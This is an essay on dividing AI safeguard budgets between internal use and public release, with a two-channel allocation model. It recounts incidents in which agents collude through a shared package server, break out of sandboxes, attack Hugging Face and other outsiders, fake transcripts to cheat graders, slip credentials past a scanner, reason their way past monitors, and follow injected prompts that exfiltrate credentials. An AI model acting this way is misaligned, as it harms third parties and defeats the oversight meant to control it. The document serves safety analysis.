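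An AI developer could likewise set a provisional level of containment based on the abilities of its previous model and the scale of the new training run, then raise or lower it as results come in. Proposed checks before staff use a model would help later in this process, but training with tools begins before then. The forecasts would sometimes be wrong, and AI developers have far less experience to base them on than virologists do. Still, the default exposure bands for new drug compounds show that starting with strict precautions is workable when a hazard is unknown.

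Strict containment would also interfere more with an AI company's work than with a virologist's. A virologist can do nearly all the necessary experiments inside a sealed laboratory and has no reason to let the virus out. Much of an AI model's value to its developer comes from connecting it to real code, real data and other people's work. Level 4 containment might suit a hacking test or a training run on self-contained tasks, but a coding agent under the same rules couldn't do the work the company's engineers need.

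## How AI agents change the risk of internal use

How much containment a model needs inside the company depends largely on whether it can act. If an engineer asks a chatbot how to free up disk space and it suggests a command that would delete the wrong files, the engineer still has to read the command and run it. An agent with access to the same machine can run the command itself, perhaps late in a long task when no one is watching.

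A chatbot for staff isn't completely safe. An employee could ask it for help with a weapon, or use its faulty code without reading it. But employees are far fewer than customers, and a chatbot gives them no access to systems that they didn't already have. With an agent, the expected harm over a week is roughly

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful act per task × damage from each act

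A company can make its agents more reliable and still end up with more risk if it also gives them more tasks and wider access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it goes from 10,000 agent tasks a week to 200,000, while the chance of a harmful act per task falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If wider access raises the damage from each harmful act from $1,000 to $10,000, the expected harm rises from $1,000 a week to $20,000.

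According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. Anthropic wrote that training and safeguards had steadily made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do kept growing with the models' capabilities and access. It gave no figure for how many agents could take down an internal service.

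Asking a person to approve each step an agent takes is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

A model's own defences offer little protection if an attacker fools the employee using it. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that hid an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 retries. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Limits on the files Claude could read and the addresses it could contact would have stopped the attack.

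### A customer's agent and the developer's own

| | Customer's agent | Developer's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the customer connects, usually its own files and accounts | Can include private code, research clusters and services that many runs share |
| Independence | Often has a user who can approve or interrupt its actions | Ranges from a supervised coding session to an overnight test that nobody is watching |
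| Number of copies | Probably more in total, but on separate tasks for separate customers | Tens of thousands in a single experiment, on shared systems |
| Duration | Limited by the product and the customer's budget | Can be much longer than the company's products allow |
| Effect on later models and safeguards | Usually none | Can work on training code and monitors, and its behaviour in training shapes the next version |

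Access is less one-sided than the table suggests, because a bank that connects an agent to its payment system may expose something more dangerous than most of what a research cluster contains. However, the agent the bank buys normally comes with blocking classifiers and other protections, and the developer can decide not to sell it at all. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because it could do too much damage, although its own staff were already using it. Those decisions can be consistent, since a company can restrict where its own agents run, but they make those restrictions important.

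The number of copies matters more when the agents can communicate. Different customers' agents generally have no contact with each other, so a trick that one discovers doesn't reach the others. Agents in an internal experiment may share a package server, a login or a cache, and can use these to leave information or files for each other.

An agent's behaviour in training can also change the model. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. A customer's agent that cheats this way doesn't normally change the model that other customers use.

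METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the chance that AI companies' internal agents would start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against the company's efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

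Each company could leave the exercise silently and remove private information about itself, so the report is probably somewhat flattering. The report was also a judgement about what agents could do. Four months later, agents at OpenAI carried out a large unauthorised operation, though METR's assessment was not specifically about hacking tests.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The events that led to the intrusion began with ordinary training tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, a service that let agents install software packages without connecting to the internet.

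On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own, which made Artifactory a message board. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

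On 26 June, agents working on the hacking test ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

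Artifactory went down late on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new runs a shared login and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

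Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They set up a new message board that day, and on 10 July one of them posted 14 Hugging Face user credentials it had found exposed online. Early on 11 July the agents extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. Within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters.

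By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off that day. In its forensic analysis, the company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, which agents were now attacking too. This was more than eight days after the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face.

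Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored on another company's service, contacted Hugging Face and worked out that the two incidents were connected. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

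So the alert that exposed the intrusion was about something else. Hugging Face might soon have made the connection itself, because it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the attack was probably between 27 June and 7 July. If it had investigated the message board before restarting the tests, it would have known that agents in supposedly separate sandboxes were working together. Stopping the June run would not have been enough, because agents in later runs carried out the intrusion and used a different flaw to get online. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

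### How the agents worked together

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

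One of the agents assigned hundreds of jobs to others, and some of those agents passed work on again. A few agents took risks that would probably make them fail their own task, because the others could learn something useful from the result. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. A safety test of one agent at a time could easily miss what agents can do together.

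Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active, more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but argued that it would help their peers.

OpenAI says the hundreds of agents that attacked another company were looking for solutions online. According to METR, they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so they could cheat without being caught. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the software to read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR believes OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

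The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found tool calls with faked output in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it analysed. These were small tests, and METR could not rule out more sophisticated cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the two findings may concern different records. If METR is right, a monitor that relies on an agent's recorded actions may sometimes read false information.

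METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It also didn't check OpenAI's account of its own safeguards, so most of what outsiders know about the missing protections comes from OpenAI.

### The missing safeguards and OpenAI's later tests

| Safeguard | During the hacking tests |
|---|---|
| Blocking classifiers | Off, to measure the models' full ability |
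| Instructions used in products | Replaced with short, generic ones |
| Automatic review of risky actions | Off |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Concentrated on staff coding, with less attention to research runs |
| Isolation from the internet | No direct connection, but an indirect route through Artifactory |
| Separation between agents | Separate sandboxes, but a shared package service |
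| Fast shutdown across the company | OpenAI was still developing the tools after the incident |

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. That rate could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and harness from one of OpenAI's products. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. The technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to that of Codex, the coding tool, in another, so it isn't quite clear whether OpenAI tested one product or both.

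OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident. The reviewer is a second model that, in products, checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent can carry them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Separately, OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

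These results are good evidence that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their setup, and that measures short of full isolation could change it. Better instructions also take little effort to write, and a company can often add them without making a hacking test useless, for example by stating which systems are out of bounds.

A 100-fold drop may still be too small when thousands of agents are running. If 10,000 agents each have a 5% chance of attacking an outside system, an average of 500 will do so. If the chance falls to 0.05%, the average falls to five, but if the agents act independently, the probability that at least one attacks is still more than 99%. The real agents didn't act independently, and one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

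OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and "can drop" suggests that the drop varied between setups. OpenAI doesn't report the starting rate for the attacks or the reviewer's false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a reviewer that flagged nearly everything would also catch the dangerous actions but be unusable.

Running a reviewer on old records also doesn't show what the agents would have done if it had blocked an action. A persistent agent might have given up or tried another route. OpenAI also knew by then what the attack looked like, which makes it easier to build a test that detects it. The reviewer might do worse against an attack that nobody has seen.

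An alert a day before the breach would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June staff had two weeks' warning, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The tests did not measure whether staff would follow that rule.

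### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day and found three incidents the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate must have been higher among runs that actually had internet access, because the review covered every run in which Claude might have had it.

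The tests used an environment built by the security firm Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. All four incidents happened without the blocking classifiers that apply to customers.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
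|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | Continued, arguing that it was in a simulation |
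| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The fourth incident dated from January 2026, and Anthropic did not notice it for about seven months. After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

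In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. It changed its mind after further experiments, in which it reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. The research model's decision to stop may have been partly luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

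In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about how far these rates apply elsewhere, partly because the models said their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tested which safeguards would have worked. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents from July, and the automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. But Anthropic's new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. OpenAI's test suggests that reading an agent's reasoning would have given enough warning in July, but Anthropic's result is a reason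 to doubt that it always would.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, intentionally gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, released on 4 August, describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

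The agents at AISI had open internet access and had not broken out of anything. They also ran without classifiers or a live monitor designed for the test. AISI says it had not reconsidered this combination of open access and missing safeguards quickly enough as models improved.

### The model OpenAI paused

OpenAI had also run into trouble with a model that a small group inside the company was using for long tasks. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had paused access to the model, several weeks after restoring limited access. Neither of OpenAI's reports identifies it as the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

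In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to the company's Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, but the model's sandbox blocked this. Earlier models had given up at this point. This one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions.

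Most controls at the time checked each action separately, so the model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led towards something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's new monitor checks the whole sequence and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks.

OpenAI then replayed a small number of staff sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to computers that other employees were using. In another, it tried to end every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out. The comparison is approximate because a replay can't reproduce the original session exactly.

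### How far the incidents apply to ordinary work

Most of these cases happened during capability tests with some safeguards deliberately off, whereas an engineer's coding agent works under different conditions. In a hacking test, testers tell the model to break into something, then run the task thousands of times. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use. The behaviour seen in staff work has been milder, and the worst actions that got past OpenAI's new monitor did little or no harm.

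But the early behaviour at OpenAI arose outside hacking tests. The agents that first tried to use Artifactory to get online were working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. On 26 May, about six weeks before the main attack, agents in an unrelated research run used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. Some of the agents that built the July message board had been trained while the earlier board was available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that unauthorised probing of systems had increased and agents' forbidden communication had become more serious.

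Capability tests are a regular part of developing a model, and these tests did real damage to companies that were not taking part in them. They can't be dismissed as unrealistic. But the clearest evidence of serious harm comes from automated runs with weak containment, while ordinary staff use has produced mostly warnings, so the tests don't show that internal agents are dangerous in general.

Impossible tasks made the problem much worse. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. At Anthropic, too, agents looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach the intended target.

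Removing broken tasks should help, and Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution. But a company can't remove them all. OpenAI did not mean to create the impossible spreadsheet task, and it says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task works as intended. Employees will also ask agents to use files that no longer exist or services that are down, so a safe agent has to give up when it can't complete a task. At AISI, some agents took unauthorised actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

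Released agents cause security problems as well. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that could let an attacker's code run on a user's computer before the user agreed to trust a project. A third party showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, send a user's other files to an attacker. Anthropic fixed these problems, but they are a good reason to keep spending on safeguards for released agents.

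These cases don't show that internal agents need less protection. In the product cases, an outsider could exploit an agent's access. In the internal cases, the agent itself attacked an outsider while trying to finish its task, though nobody had asked it to harm a real target. Protection against the first problem won't necessarily prevent the second. The same model may also be safer outside the company than inside. When GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, it was running without the classifiers that its customers' traffic passes through.

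A count of known incidents also cannot establish which use is riskier, because internal failures stay hidden more easily. Even the victims may not notice them. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had known that Claude was in its systems.

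## Whether allocating by risk would reverse the priorities

Reversing the priorities could mean starting safeguards before internal use rather than before release, spending the next unit of the safeguard budget on internal use, or giving internal use more than half of the budget. The case for starting earlier is strong for any model with tools, because agents have already damaged other companies' systems during tests. The case for spending the next unit on internal use is fairly good, at least for 2025 and the first half of 2026. There is little evidence that internal use should get most of the budget.

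A company can make one of these changes without the others. Anthropic delayed staff use of Mythos Preview by a day so that a safeguard would come first, which barely affects the total. A company that has spent 95 units on release and 5 on internal use would have to spend the next 90 on internal use before the totals matched.

### Why the larger risk may not need the larger share

A budget allocated by risk should follow marginal risk reduction, which is the fall in expected harm from the next unit of spending. This can differ from dividing the budget in proportion to the size of each risk, because a large risk may be very hard to reduce and a small one may cost almost nothing to remove.

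The method used to rank risks can greatly affect how much risk a budget removes. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated organisations choosing which risks to pay to reduce. Ranking risks by a simple formula such as probability times impact, as many commercial tools do, achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same money. Ranking the options by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets. Cox assumed that the options didn't affect each other. AI safeguards often do, so these percentages may not apply to them.

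In public health, Yaylali, Farnham and colleagues (2018) calculated how American health departments could prevent the most HIV infections with their federal money, in *Optimal allocation of HIV prevention funds for state health departments*. Preventing one infection cost about $130,000 by testing men who have sex with men outside clinics, and about $116 million through behavioural programmes for HIV-negative heterosexuals. The model funded the cheapest way to prevent an infection until that programme reached as many people as it could in a year, then funded the next cheapest.

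In the states with the fewest cases, the better programmes soon ran out of people to reach. The model then put 43% of the money into the $116 million programme because no other programme could use it. A programme can therefore receive a large share of a budget simply because the better options have no use for more money.

### A model with two channels

A simple model shows how the three kinds of reversal can come apart. It treats internal use and external release as two channels, each with its own risk:

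remaining risk in channel i = A_i × exp(−k_i × x_i)

Here A is the risk without any safeguards, x is the amount spent, and k is how well spending works. If k is 0.05, each unit removes about 5% of whatever risk is left, and 14 units cut the risk in half. The next unit spent on a channel therefore reduces risk by about

k_i × A_i × exp(−k_i × x_i)

which is k times the remaining risk. If this figure is higher in one channel, the company can do better by moving a unit there from the other. The best split is the one at which the two figures are equal, unless one channel is so much riskier that it should get everything.

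All the numbers in the next two examples are invented, including the budget of 100 units.

#### Ten times the risk

Suppose k is 0.05 in both channels, and the risk without safeguards is 1,000 for internal use and 100 for release. Dividing the budget in proportion to risk gives internal use 91 units and release 9. To find the best split, let x be the internal spending and set the two marginal reductions equal. Since k is the same on both sides, it cancels:

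1,000 × exp(−0.05x) = 100 × exp(−0.05 × (100 − x))

Dividing by 100 and taking logarithms gives

2.303 − 0.05x = −5 + 0.05x

so 0.1x = 7.303, and x is about 73. Internal use gets 73 units and release gets 27.

| Internal / release | Internal risk left | External risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 / 9 | 11 | 63 | 74 |
| 73 / 27 | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| 50 / 50 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| 5 / 95 | 779 | 1 | 780 |

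The proportional split leaves about 43% more risk than the best one, because it keeps spending on internal use after release has become the larger remaining risk. To find the best split, the company can spend its units one at a time, each where the remaining risk is larger. The first 46 go to internal use and bring its risk down from 1,000 to 100, level with release. The company then divides the other 54 equally, 27 to each. This is called a water-filling rule, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor fills the deepest part first and then rises evenly. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) has a similar rule for dividing a fixed financial reserve among several units.

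The best split also depends on the size of the budget. A company with only 40 units should spend all of them on internal use, whereas a proportional split would leave some for public release.

A defender facing a deliberate attacker may want to minimize the larger of the two losses rather than their total. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) solves that problem for two sites, and its formula also gives 73 to 27 for these numbers. The two aims give the same result here only because spending is equally effective in both channels.

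#### Equal risks, but cheaper safeguards inside

Now suppose that the risk without safeguards is 100 in each channel, but spending works twice as well internally, with k at 0.10 for internal use and 0.05 for release. The best split satisfies

0.10 × 100 × exp(−0.10x) = 0.05 × 100 × exp(−0.05 × (100 − x))

Dividing both sides by 5 and taking logarithms gives

0.693 − 0.10x = −5 + 0.05x

so 0.15x = 5.693, and x is about 38. Internal use gets 38 units and release gets 62, even though each unit works better internally. The internal risk falls so quickly that the company soon has more to gain from spending on release. A review of HIV funding, *The past, present and future of HIV, AIDS and resource allocation*, makes a similar point: if changing the behaviour of the general population costs much more than changing that of sex workers, it may be logical to give the general population more money.

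Suppose the company starts with 5 units on internal use and 95 on release. The remaining internal risk is 100 × exp(−0.5), or 60.7, and spending more there removes risk at a rate of 0.10 × 60.7, or 6.07 per unit. The remaining external risk is 100 × exp(−4.75), or 0.87, and spending more there removes only 0.043 per unit. The next unit therefore removes about 140 times as much risk if the company spends it on internal use.

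So this company should immediately shift much more of its safeguard budget to internal use, but keep that share well below half. Raising it from 5 units to 38 cuts the total remaining risk from about 61 to 7. Internal use would warrant half the budget only if its risk without safeguards were about six times that of release.

The advantage of spending the next unit on internal use also shrinks quickly. Once the company has moved 20 units, leaving 25 on internal use and 75 on public release, another unit does only about seven times more good internally. A report that internal use was badly neglected last year is therefore weak evidence about where the next unit should go today.

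Real safeguards don't follow such smooth curves. A partly built sandbox may protect no better than none, so early spending could achieve nothing until the company finishes it. An attacker or an agent may also look for whichever route the company has left open. The closest formal work, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), addresses how to divide computing power between safety and capability, not between internal use and release.

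### The published risk ratings

To apply the model, a company would need to know, for each channel, the risk without safeguards, how spending affects that risk, and the current budget. No company has published all of these. Anthropic's published ratings for several kinds of catastrophic risk are among the best public evidence on relative risk, but they are much too coarse for the formula.

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from four threats. It rated sabotage by its own models, automated research, and help with known types of chemical or biological weapon as very low. It gave the highest rating, low with "substantial uncertainty", to help with new types of weapon, a threat that comes from people misusing a model. On those ratings alone, misuse deserved at least as much attention as harmful acts by the model. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned models to low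 and corrected its rating for known weapons to low, so the ratings no longer distinguished between misuse and misalignment.

Risk ratings such as "low" have no fixed meaning, as thezvi points out. If "low" covers everything from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000, two risks with the same rating could differ tenfold, as much as the channels differ in the 73-to-27 example. The ratings are also sorted by type of threat rather than by stage, and the same type of threat can arise both in internal use and after release. For example, an employee could misuse a model to design a weapon, and a released model could sabotage a customer.

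The ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. They help in deciding where to spend the next unit of the budget, since the marginal risk reduction is k times the remaining risk. If two threats really had equal remaining risk, the next unit should go where spending works better. But the ratings aren't enough to decide how to divide the whole budget, because a low rating may reflect either a small danger or a large one that the company already spends heavily to control.

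Anthropic's August report directly compares the stages only once, when it claims that catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely in external use than in internal use. The same claim describes external harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", while the matching claims about internal use are worded "likely". So Anthropic thought the danger was greater inside the company, but that its protection was better there too. This supports starting internal safeguards earlier. It is much weaker support for putting additional resources into internal rather than external safeguards, because the stronger protection may have brought the remaining internal risk below the external one.

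A rating can also rise without a new measurement of the risk. In the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the higher rating for misalignment to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in hacking tests.

Outside review has helped a little. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. That threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, so it concerns what models do inside the company. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive private data. Anthropic allowed publication of METR's main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping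 other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

### The case for spending more on internal use

The strongest argument for spending on internal safeguards is the damage an agent could do with the access it has inside an AI company. In February, Anthropic judged that sabotage by its models could do nearly as much harm as the other catastrophes it worried about most, because it could make those catastrophes much more likely. It considered serious harm very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a weak model did, but highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do.

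Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. Six mainly involve the developer's own systems: a model could do poor safety research generally, undermine particular safety projects, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or keep a hidden deployment running. The other two would take place at other AI developers and in major governments. The list shows that Anthropic's analysts expected most of the opportunities to be internal. It doesn't show that internal use carries three-quarters of the risk, since one of the external routes could be likelier than all the internal ones combined.

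Stix and colleagues describe another harm that customer filters could not prevent. A company could automate its research, pull far ahead of everyone else and gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. This could happen even if the company kept control of the model, so a monitor that looks for disobedient agents would not prevent it. They do not estimate how likely this scenario is. A company that took it seriously would have to spend money on oversight of its own executives.

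They also predicted that companies might hold back their best models to keep a competitive advantage. If so, more of the risk would come from models that never reach customers. Anthropic's August report described an internal-only model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that Anthropic might have kept it in house because it was specialised or dangerous, or because releasing it would help competitors. Customers couldn't misuse Model 2, so all the safeguards it needed were internal.

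More spending on release safeguards may also add little protection now. In the safety document for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called its hacking safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible". Internally, it still lacked basic protections, and it admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A company in that position can probably reduce risk more by adding a second layer internally than by slightly improving an already strong customer filter.

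Anthropic acted as if it agreed when it reassigned engineers to security in the spring. Most teams had finished their planned work by early summer, as one would expect if the first internal improvements were the most valuable. But the July incidents exposed gaps that the effort had missed, so there was still useful work to do.

### The case for spending on release

Misuse by outsiders can be catastrophic too. Anthropic's February report considers a group with expert help using a model to create a new biological weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Severity alone is therefore not a reason to prioritise safeguards on internal use, and release adds a vast number of people who might attempt misuse.

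People have also used released models to do documented harm. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. That November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. The internal failures that came to light in 2026 had known effects on a broadly similar scale, with a handful of break-ins and 15 systems that installed a malicious package. Nobody can turn these counts into rates, because much of the harm from both released models and internal failures probably went unnoticed.

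But the comparison weakens the idea that release is already safe enough to need no more money. The criminals succeeded despite Anthropic's safeguards for customers, whereas the internal failures happened with many of those safeguards off. Attackers also keep looking for new jailbreaks, so a filter becomes less effective unless the company keeps repairing it. In the model, a unit spent on release last year reduces risk permanently. In practice, external risk could rise again within weeks if a company moved its jailbreak team to internal work. Putting new money into internal safeguards is safer than funding them by cutting safeguards at release.

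The strongest argument against giving internal use most of the budget is that many of its problems look easy to fix. Anthropic disclosed, and The Next Web reported, that weapons classifiers it had already built did not run on its contractors' exchanges. In OpenAI's later tests, a product's instructions and software sometimes cut attacks on outside systems more than 100-fold, which also suggests that safeguards a company already has can reduce some internal risk. These cases support spending the next unit of the budget on internal use, but they also suggest that internal use may need fewer units in total, as in the 38-to-62 example.

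Extending a safeguard still costs money, however, and may require changing it. Monitoring uses computing power, so its running cost grows with the number of agents, even if the monitor cost little to build. Anthropic had to modify its new classifier before using it in reinforcement learning. If a model loses reward whenever the classifier catches it, training may teach the model to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well.

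Staff time is another limit. Anthropic's offline monitors pass suspicious activity through a second stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. According to thezvi, in two of the cases Anthropic tested, this stage also discarded most of the real problems the first stage had found. Researchers read only about 50 of the remaining records a week. Spending more on the first stage would achieve little if the second stage discards what it finds or nobody has time to read it. As with the HIV programmes, the best option can run out of capacity, though Anthropic could presumably hire more readers or improve the filter.

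The argument for putting additional resources into internal safeguards was weaker by the end of 2026 than it had been in the spring, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both greatly extended their monitoring. If those monitors work well, the two companies may already have made the most valuable internal improvements. A company that still runs agents without monitoring should almost certainly put additional resources into internal safeguards first.

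### Safeguards that protect both

The allocation model assumes that each unit of resources goes to either internal use or public release, but some safeguards reduce risk in both. If a company trains an AI model not to cheat, that training applies when staff use the model and later when customers do.

Anthropic tested what happens without this kind of protection by training an early version of a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then gave the model simulated tasks, with another AI model supplying the results of its actions so that they could do no real harm. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It also tampered with its own scoring, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building biological weapons, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring.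 In the hacking simulations, it behaved worse than both the version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models.

An attack on company systems is mainly a danger during internal use, while weapons advice is mainly a danger after release. The same flawed training environments produced both, so removing them makes both internal use and public release safer. The experiment was an extreme case, because a normal training run mixes a few flawed environments with many sound ones. The experiment doesn't show how much harm those few would do. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents in its released models, but has not shown this directly.

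Accounting for safeguards shared between internal use and release is largely arbitrary. A company could charge the repair of training environments to internal use, because that is when the work happens, or to release, because customers are the main users of the finished model. If a shared safeguard takes up 50 units of a 100-unit budget, reclassifying it could change the budget from 75% for release to 75% for internal use without changing any protection.

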